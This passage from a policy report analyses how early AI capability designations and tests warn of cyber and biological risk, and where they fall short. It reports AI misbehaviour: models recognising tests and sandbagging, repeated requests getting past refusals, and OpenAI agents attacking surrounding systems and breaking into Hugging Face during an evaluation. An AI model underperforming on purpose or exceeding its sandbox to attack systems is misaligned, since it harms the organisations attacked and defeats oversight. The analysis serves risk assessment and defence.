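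Weak prompting or poor tools during the test also hide ability. Mozilla used AI models to search the code of its Firefox browser for security flaws, and the results improved greatly within a few months. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes this both to better models and to better techniques for steering and combining them. An evaluator who tests a model only once, at release, will miss any gains from techniques developed later. AISI acknowledges a similar weakness in its tests of open-weight models, where it made no special effort to draw out their best performance, but it thinks the resulting underestimate is slight.

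Larger computing budgets raised scores on AISI's cyber range. They can also raise a model's performance long after it is tested, and falling prices let more people afford them. At advertised prices, one full-length run with Claude Opus 4.5 costs $85, enough for about 71 runs with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro at $1.19 each. DeepSeek's model was weaker on that range, which limits the value of the extra runs.

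Models that recognise tests are the hardest problem to allow for. When a model detects an evaluation, it may hide an ability that it would use elsewhere. Stelling and colleagues list such concealment among the reasons why AI companies can't simply learn from accidents as older industries did. There seems to be no public estimate of how many months of warning could be lost this way. More frequent testing wouldn't help if the model hid the ability every time.

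All four problems make a reassuring result less reliable than an alarming one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, telling Canadian legislators that tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". In February 2026, after extensive tests of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that the model would help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. It expected that ruling out the next threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible". A developer that waits for a clear result may therefore never get one, and should decide in advance what it will do if the tests are inconclusive.

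### When anyone can download the ability

A second period starts when a closed model reaches the required level and ends when an open-weight model does. After that, the original developer's safeguards no longer prevent anyone from getting the ability.

In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), Epoch AI measured this lag on its general capability index and found that it had averaged four months since January. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when the Chinese company Moonshot released it in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, so the open model was at least five months behind.

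In cyber tasks, AISI found in July 2026 that the best open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several other estimates:

| Ability | Estimate published | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| General index (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Narrow cyber tasks and ranges (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in most of 2025 |
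| Furniture assembly from photos (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cyber index (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The gap narrowed in AISI's tests but widened slightly on Epoch AI's general index, so it isn't clear from these figures whether it is closing. A forecaster should use the lag for the ability that the limiting step requires.

The true gap may be longer than the general index suggests. Epoch AI also measures the gap as eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, argues from private tests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it adds that some companies hosting open models may run them badly, making them look worse. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less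 capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a similar result for Kimi K3, which replaced GLM-5.2 as the leading open model. Defence planners should probably still use the short end of the range, since a late defence is usually worse than an early one.

Once a model's weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor its use, filter requests, ban users or withdraw it. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests still has some effect, but anyone with the weights can often undo it. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but repeating the request a few times got past the refusal. Kimi K3 helped with offensive cyber work without refusing, according to The Decoder. Anterola and colleagues account for this by multiplying expected harm by an exposure factor, which is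 1 for a public service, lower for restricted access, and can be above 1 for open weights. They offer these values only as illustrations, because evidence on this part of their model is especially thin.

Some companies have tried to slow the spread of AI models that can exploit security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary delay with the lasting controls at OpenAI and Anthropic, which make organisations register before they can use the most capable of these models. Lasting controls are stronger, but they cover only the companies' own models. If a developer waited until release to respond, then took one month to decide on safeguards and six to build them, they would be ready seven months after release. By then an open model might already offer the same ability without safeguards.

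That leaves defences outside the model, many of which take longer. Software flaws can be found and fixed quickly, but getting the fixes to users is slower. Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, quoted in Willison (2026), says a single release fixed 271 flaws found with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after it ships a fix, because some people are slow to update. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

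jyn, in *a year to fix security*, likewise argues that the best AI models can find and repair flaws quickly and that deployment is the hard part. It is harder still for organisations without Mozilla's engineers. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI points out that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

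For biological workflows, an important outside defence is for suppliers to check who is ordering and why. There seems to be no documented figure for how long it takes to introduce such checks across an industry. It could take a long time, because a buyer refused by one supplier can try another, so the protection depends on the remaining suppliers adopting the checks too.

The lag between closed and open models helps defenders only if they use it to prepare. Suppose an outside defence takes twelve months to put in place and open models trail closed ones by four to seven months. To have the defence ready when open models reach the required level, work would have to begin five to eight months before the first closed model reaches it, so a warning issued when that closed model comes out would be too late.

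### Comparing a false alarm with a late one

Nobody can be sure, at the time, that an alarm is justified. Let p be the probability that waiting would make the response too late, F the cost of acting when waiting would have been fine, and L the cost of being late. Acting now has the lower expected cost if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means

p > F / (F + L).

If the two errors are equally bad, the developer should act once p passes 50%. If being late is nine times as bad, the developer should act at 10%, and if 99 times as bad, at 1%.

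Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion a year for global cybercrime damage without AI, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Suppose a late response would raise that damage by 1% for six months, costing $2.5 billion, and an unnecessary restriction over the same period would cost $250 million. The developer should then act once the probability that the restriction is needed reaches 9%. That threshold would be 33% with the lowest damage estimate and 5% with the highest. The damage figure includes spending on defence and is only a rough guide, and the cost of the restriction is invented, so the example mainly shows how much the threshold depends on estimates that few people have made.

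False alarms do harm when they lead to restrictions that keep useful tools from honest users, including defenders. The Next Web notes that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July break-in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos considers that claim overstated. Repeated false alarms may also make people slower to respond to a real one.

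A developer acting in its own interest would probably wait for a higher probability than the public would want before responding, because it bears much of the cost of an unnecessary delay, while most of the harm from a late response falls on other people. SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, but that is small compared with the losses in the example, and it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

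The threshold also depends on the response. A two-week delay to a release does little harm and is easy to reverse, so a small probability can justify it. Releasing the weights can't be reversed, which is a reason to settle doubts beforehand. A year-long restriction on a widely used model needs stronger evidence than a short delay.

The hypothetical forecast from December 2026 in the previous section shows how to apply the rule. It concerned downloadable models, so the response has to come from defences outside the models. Suppose those take one month to agree on and six to build. If work starts at once, they will be ready in July 2027. If the planners wait for another test in June, they will be ready in January 2028. On the forecast's assumptions, the chance that the closing date comes before the defences are ready is about 4% if they are ready in July and 17% if they are ready in January.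 Waiting therefore adds about 13 percentage points to the chance of being late, and the planners should start now if being late would do more than about seven times as much harm as starting six months too early.

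## Whether designations have warned in time

AI developers announce when a model reaches a capability threshold, and planners who need months of warning might hope to get it from these designations. The designations go back to May 2025 in biology and February 2026 in cyber operations, which is long enough for a rough check of whether they come early enough. Nobody knows when the weakest steps of any real workflow stop limiting risk, so the check has to use other events as substitutes. In cyber, the best substitutes are the first complete run of AISI's 32-step simulated attack and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

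### What the thresholds require

Anterola and colleagues collected the threshold wording that three developers had in force in July 2026. The table gives a shortened version and the basis for each threshold.

| Developer and level | What the model must do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | Whole workflow, or particular steps |
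| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems unaided, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets | Particular steps, or whole workflow |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Give enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Overall uplift |
| Anthropic, cyber | No threshold | None |
| OpenAI, biology, High | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Overall uplift |
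| OpenAI, biology, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the development work unaided | Overall uplift, or most of the workflow |
| Anthropic, chemical and biological, lower | "Significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Overall uplift |
| Anthropic, chemical and biological, upper | "Significantly help" stronger actors, such as expert-backed teams, to do far more damage than past catastrophes | Overall uplift |
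| Google DeepMind, biology | Give actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm at severe scale | Overall uplift |

None of these thresholds requires separate ratings of several abilities, as a profile-based designation would. OpenAI's cyber levels come closest because they name particular steps, but a model can reach them with one strong ability. The uplift thresholds require the developer to judge the combined effect of all the model's strengths and weaknesses. In both cases, outsiders learn that a model has reached the threshold but not which step still limits actors.

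The developers also measure uplift against different baselines. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 for its High level in biology, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI for its cyber threshold. With a fixed baseline, a model no better than a predecessor that qualified will also qualify, and a much better one gets the same label. Anterola and colleagues add that a model could meet OpenAI's High level in cyber without meeting Google DeepMind's threshold, because OpenAI's level depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm is expected.

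*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from April 2025, objects to the word "automating" in OpenAI's High threshold for cyber. AI could make human attackers far more effective before it automates anything, so skilled attackers might reach their closing date while the model is still below the threshold. More broadly, Stelling and colleagues found that developers' thresholds often use words such as "severe" without a measurable condition, which makes it hard to predict when a company will declare a threshold crossed.

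The wording may also have changed since July. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI was rewriting its framework, most of which dates from 2023. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to staff use, and another before public release. Anthropic has said it will probably revise its wording on biology. Forecasters should therefore check the current texts before relying on the table.

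OpenAI's latest proposal relies more on a single overall measure. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. They would base these limits on perplexity (how well a model predicts the next part of a text) and other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Such reasoning probably explains much of the recent progress on long tasks, so a limit set mainly by perplexity could miss improvement in the steps that used to hold AI back.

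### The cyber record

| Date | Event | Cyber designation of the models involved |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | OpenAI says it is planning as though every new model could reach High | None yet |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex | High, as a precaution |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview completes the 32-step attack, and so does GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview: none. GPT-5.5: High |
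| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face during a test | GPT-5.6 Sol: High. Research prototype: none known |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI says it cannot rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra | Undecided |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI announces that Astra meets the Critical threshold | Critical |

The earliest warning was a forecast based on a trend reported in Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of hacking puzzles in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI expected the trend to continue, so it began evaluating each new model as though it could be High. It did so about four months before the first complete simulated attack and seven months before the break-in.

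The February designation came two months before the first complete attack. That is too little time to build safeguards from nothing if the work takes six months, as assumed in the response calendar, but OpenAI had been preparing since at least December.

Anterola and colleagues present GPT-5.5 as a case in which a threshold worked, because OpenAI had set a condition in advance, the model met it, and safeguards followed. That seems generous, since OpenAI had already applied the High level to GPT-5.3-Codex, which never finished the attack. The complete attacks in April therefore only confirmed a level that OpenAI was already using.

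Anyone waiting for a cyber designation from Anthropic would have had no warning. Version 2.2 of its safety framework described a dangerous level of cyber ability but left the exact threshold undecided. Version 3.0 dropped the category in February 2026, two months before an Anthropic model became the first to complete the attack. Anterola and colleagues judge that Mythos Preview met OpenAI's definition of High, but Anthropic's framework required no response. California's SB-53 could not have forced a response either, because it penalises a developer only for breaking its own framework.

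Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that two models took part in the July break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, and that the research model was the main driver. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and says it was a prototype never intended for release (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High but does not seem to have published a designation for the prototype.

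This gap matters because, under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a High model needs safeguards before deployment, and only a Critical one also needs them during development. The break-in came five months after OpenAI's first High designation, during an internal evaluation with reduced safeguards. OpenAI later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented it. The company had therefore built safeguards that might well have worked, but had not fully applied them to the evaluation.

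A capability designation also leaves out how a model is inclined to behave. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests that gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the break-in, along with a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none, although Astra has the higher designation. OpenAI was testing its own models, without the usual cyber safeguards, so the results don't show how either model behaves in normal use. But they suggest that capability level is a poor guide to this sort of incident. Bad behaviour in earlier tests is probably a better guide, and Axios reports that OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before the breach.

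Astra had no part in the break-in, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) treats the two as separate. The Critical designation came 25 days after OpenAI first said, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule that level out. OpenAI announced this the day after reaching the conclusion, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. Those weeks gave people outside the company useful warning before the model's release. But the Critical level is supposed to govern development too, and OpenAI had no warning of the ability itself because the model already existed.

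The evidence OpenAI published for the designation mostly concerns particular steps. Astra had a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that one. In expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in well-protected software and turned them into working attacks. Evidence about a whole intrusion into a hardened network came three months later, when AISI published its Zero Energy results. OpenAI could announce the Critical level before then because the level's wording doesn't require a complete attack.

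### The biological record

Anthropic made the first biological designation in May 2025, when it provisionally declared, as a precaution, that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's lower level. OpenAI warned in June that its models were approaching High, and in July it gave that rating to ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks for the user. It also treated GPT-5 as High in August, although it said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold. Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro in November and found that the model did not reach the company's only biological threshold.

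The precautionary designations probably came early for novices. The models in the novice trial included Claude Opus 4, and access to AI did not significantly increase the number of people who finished the three core tasks. The developers therefore had time to add safeguards before novices could use such models to complete a whole workflow. How much time is unknown, because no public trial has repeated the test with newer models.

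According to Anterola and colleagues, neither company had declared its higher level for the models they had reviewed up to April 2026. That is weak evidence that the higher level was far away, because Anthropic has doubts about how its own levels are worded. In its April 2026 safety document for Claude Opus 4.7, the company wrote of the lower level that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold". It also conceded that "many models already" give significant help if the higher level's wording is read literally, but it rejected that reading because it doesn't match the risks the framework is meant to address.

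A forecaster who read the published wording literally would have expected the upper designation before April 2026. Anthropic's framework also no longer lists the test results that would show that a model had crossed the threshold. It requires a convincing argument about risk, which the company makes for each model, so forecasters have no fixed score to extrapolate towards.

For one of its tests, Anthropic set a numerical warning level of 2 in advance. In trials with experts, Claude Opus 4 raised the scores of written protocols by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below that level. Anthropic then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues point out that the trials were small and reported no confidence intervals, so both changes could be noise. Opus 4.6 might also have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed.

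Anterola and colleagues put Claude Opus 4 at about 35% on SecureBio's troubleshooting test and GPT-5.5, released eleven months later, at about 52%. Over that period, Anthropic and OpenAI kept the designations they had assigned in mid-2025.

A precautionary designation gives more time because it requires little evidence, but for the same reason it gives a forecaster little information. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that a model really lifts novices over the threshold. If the developer designates 95% of the models that can do so and 60% of those that fall just short, a designation raises her estimate only to 40%, while a decision not to designate would lower it to 5%. After a designation, she learns nothing more from the labels until the developer designates a model at the upper level, which concerns more skilled actors. In the meantime, a novice's chance of finishing the workflow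 could rise tenfold without any change in the label.

### Four triggers on the same data

AISI's results on its 32-step attack are the only public series detailed enough for comparing warning triggers. The table shows when each trigger would have fired if someone had tested each model on the range as soon as it came out.

| Trigger | Would have fired | Warning before the first complete attack |
|---|---|---|
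| Average score reaches a third of the steps | November 2025 | More than four months |
| Average score reaches half of the steps | February 2026 | About two months |
| Weakest step succeeds half the time, if all steps are equally hard | August 2024 | 20 months |
| Weakest step succeeds half the time, if only two steps are hard | About April 2026 | None |
| One complete attack | April 2026 | None |
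| Forecast closing date is within 13 months | November 2025 to February 2026 | Two to more than four months |

The average score is simple to measure and would have given some warning, but how much depends on the trigger level and the token budget. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, exactly half of the total, so a trigger at 17 would not have fired until the complete attacks began. If a tenfold smaller budget had cut every score by the largest amount that Anterola and colleagues report, the leading models of April would have averaged about 14 steps, too few to reach a trigger set at half.

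That trigger would also have flagged Claude Opus 4.6 rather than GPT-5.3-Codex, the model OpenAI designated in February. GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 11, which was below the trigger. Anthropic, which developed Claude Opus 4.6, had no cyber threshold.

Watching the weakest step could give the longest warning or none, depending on how difficulty is spread across the workflow. If all 32 steps are equally hard, GPT-4o already succeeded at each one 63% of the time, and a trigger set at 50% would have been a false alarm for well over a year. If 30 steps never fail and two are equally hard, those two reach 50% only when a quarter of full attacks succeed, which is roughly where models were in April. A lower trigger would help in the second case. When each hard step succeeds 22% of the time, ten separate tests of one step have a 92% chance of producing at least one success, while ten full attacks have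 only a 39% chance. AISI would need to publish success rates for individual steps before anyone could set this trigger well.

A forecast uses the trend as well as the latest score. If all steps are equally hard, GPT-4o's score implies that it failed 37% of steps, and Claude Opus 4.5's implies 7.7%. On that trend, the failure rate would fall to 2.1%, low enough for half of all attacks to succeed, around November 2026. A developer that needed 13 months of warning, the longest case in the response calendar, would have had to act in November 2025. But GPT-4o had a smaller token budget, and allowing for that moves the forecast to early 2027 and the date for acting to early 2026.

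Once Claude Opus 4.6's score was available in February, the same method would have given a closing date of about July. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished six of its ten attacks soon after AISI's April report, so the November forecast was about six months too late and the February forecast perhaps two months too late. No version of this trigger would have provided the 13 months. It would still have prompted the developer to start work before any model had finished the attack, and a wide range around the forecast date would have been a reason to start sooner.

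### A trigger that one success always satisfies

The minimum threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose is close to the "one complete attack" row. A single success always meets it, regardless of the confidence interval. They defend a yes-or-no rule on the grounds that it is harder to dispute than a particular rate, which is fair, but the rule makes the result depend on whether a capable model happens to succeed during the test.

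Raising the threshold would cause a different problem. If the lower end of the interval had to exceed 5% instead of zero, a model would need three successes in ten. GPT-5.5 would fall short on OpenAI's count of two but pass on AISI's count of three, so the designation would depend on whose runs were used.

For early warning, it would be better to require safeguards unless the developer's tests rule out a completion rate above, say, 10%. That takes 29 failures in a row, which would cost about $2,500 if each run cost as much as a full-length run with Claude Opus 4.5. Neither Claude Opus 4.6 nor GPT-5.3-Codex had enough published runs in February to meet this standard. Their developers would have had to apply safeguards or keep testing, and more testing might have produced the first complete attack two months earlier.

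Anterola and colleagues intend their rule as the lowest of several levels. Higher levels would cover finding and exploiting unknown flaws, and breaking into hardened networks. They would track different skills separately, because one outside analysis put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits but showed a less clear lead in finding flaws. This scheme is closer to a profile-based designation than anything in the companies' frameworks.

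### What a profile would look like in biology

Biology has no end-to-end test that could provide a similar series, so a trigger there has to be based on separate barriers. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, proposes one threshold for identifying dangerous pathogens, one for coaching people in laboratory skills and one for helping them plan an operation. In a study, AI would meet the laboratory threshold if it enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to complete a demanding laboratory task, and the planning threshold if a panel of experts found AI-assisted plans satisfactory.

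If AI crossed both without further safeguards, Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed his work gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. His 90% range for the higher figure runs from 0.15% to 13%, so the size of the risk is far less certain than the direction of the change.

The novice trial is the closest public test of the coaching threshold. The share of novices finishing the three core tasks was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI, and the upper end of the 95% interval was an increase of only about 7 points. On that evidence, mid-2025 models had probably not crossed the threshold, at least for tasks like these. A profile would have listed laboratory coaching as "not yet" in the same months that Anthropic and OpenAI were applying their precautionary labels.

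### Three readings of the record

Some people conclude that the remaining physical steps leave time before restrictions are needed. If obtaining what is needed and doing the hands-on work together succeed 1% of the time, better advice from a model can't raise the success rate of the whole workflow above 1%. The biological record fits this, since models outscored experts on written tests while novices who used models improved little in the laboratory. On this view, restricting useful models because of skills that aren't the limiting ones would do harm and barely improve safety.

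The argument is strong for novices in biology but hardly applies to cyber operations, which have no physical steps of this kind. Anterola and colleagues accept it only as a time-limited assumption that needs monitoring. They think automated laboratories and specialised design tools are weakening the physical barriers. None of the biological tests they reviewed measures the delivery stage directly, so the barrier there could weaken without anyone noticing.

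Others object that profiles give false reassurance. A rule that warns only when a profile shows every required ability gives an all-clear if even one rating is too low. If a model has all five abilities a workflow needs, and each test has an independent 10% chance of missing the ability it measures, the profile will wrongly show a gap 41% of the time. The apparent dip at Claude Opus 4.6 may be an example, if the model recognised the trial. The actor may also be able to do the weak step himself, and evaluators can rate only the steps they have thought of. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers score near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks.

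This objection is strongest when a profile is used to withhold safeguards and weaker when it is used to decide which step to test next. A single overall grade doesn't avoid the problem, because the developer still has to guess how much the weak steps matter but doesn't publish the guess.

The argument for designating early, as a precaution, is that safeguards take months and certainty comes too late. OpenAI gave its best warnings when it acted before it had proof, on biology in June 2025 and on cyber in December. When being late does far more harm than a false alarm, even a 10% chance of danger can justify acting, and few tests can show that the chance is lower than that. A precautionary rule also works when a model's results are ambiguous, as they now usually are in biology.

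A designation can serve as a warning only once per level. When every leading model has the same label, the label no longer separates a small risk from a large one, and the next level up may be so burdensome to declare that a company looks for reasons not to. The July break-in also shows that an early designation doesn't help if the safeguards it requires don't cover where the model is running.

Some of the evidence that would decide between these readings is easy to get. AISI could publish step-by-step results for the models it has already tested. Profiles would deserve more trust if the weakest steps in February had been improving in a way that pointed to complete attacks in April, and less if those steps had seemed beyond the models until one completed an attack. Evaluators could also retest older models with larger budgets and better tools, and count how many low ratings had been wrong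 at the time.

In biology, the most informative test would be the repeat of the novice trial proposed earlier. If few people with good plans succeeded at the bench, the physical steps would still be limiting the risk and leaving time to respond. If the success rate rose sharply, they would no longer be doing so, and the precautionary labels of 2025 would have come at about the right moment. A trial with experts would matter just as much, because the upper levels concern experts.

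The case for precaution also depends on how much harm false alarms do, and developers hold most of the evidence on this. OpenAI has said that Astra's safeguards will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security. If it published how often that happens and how long its safeguards took to build, outsiders could work out how early a designation must come for its benefits to outweigh its drawbacks.
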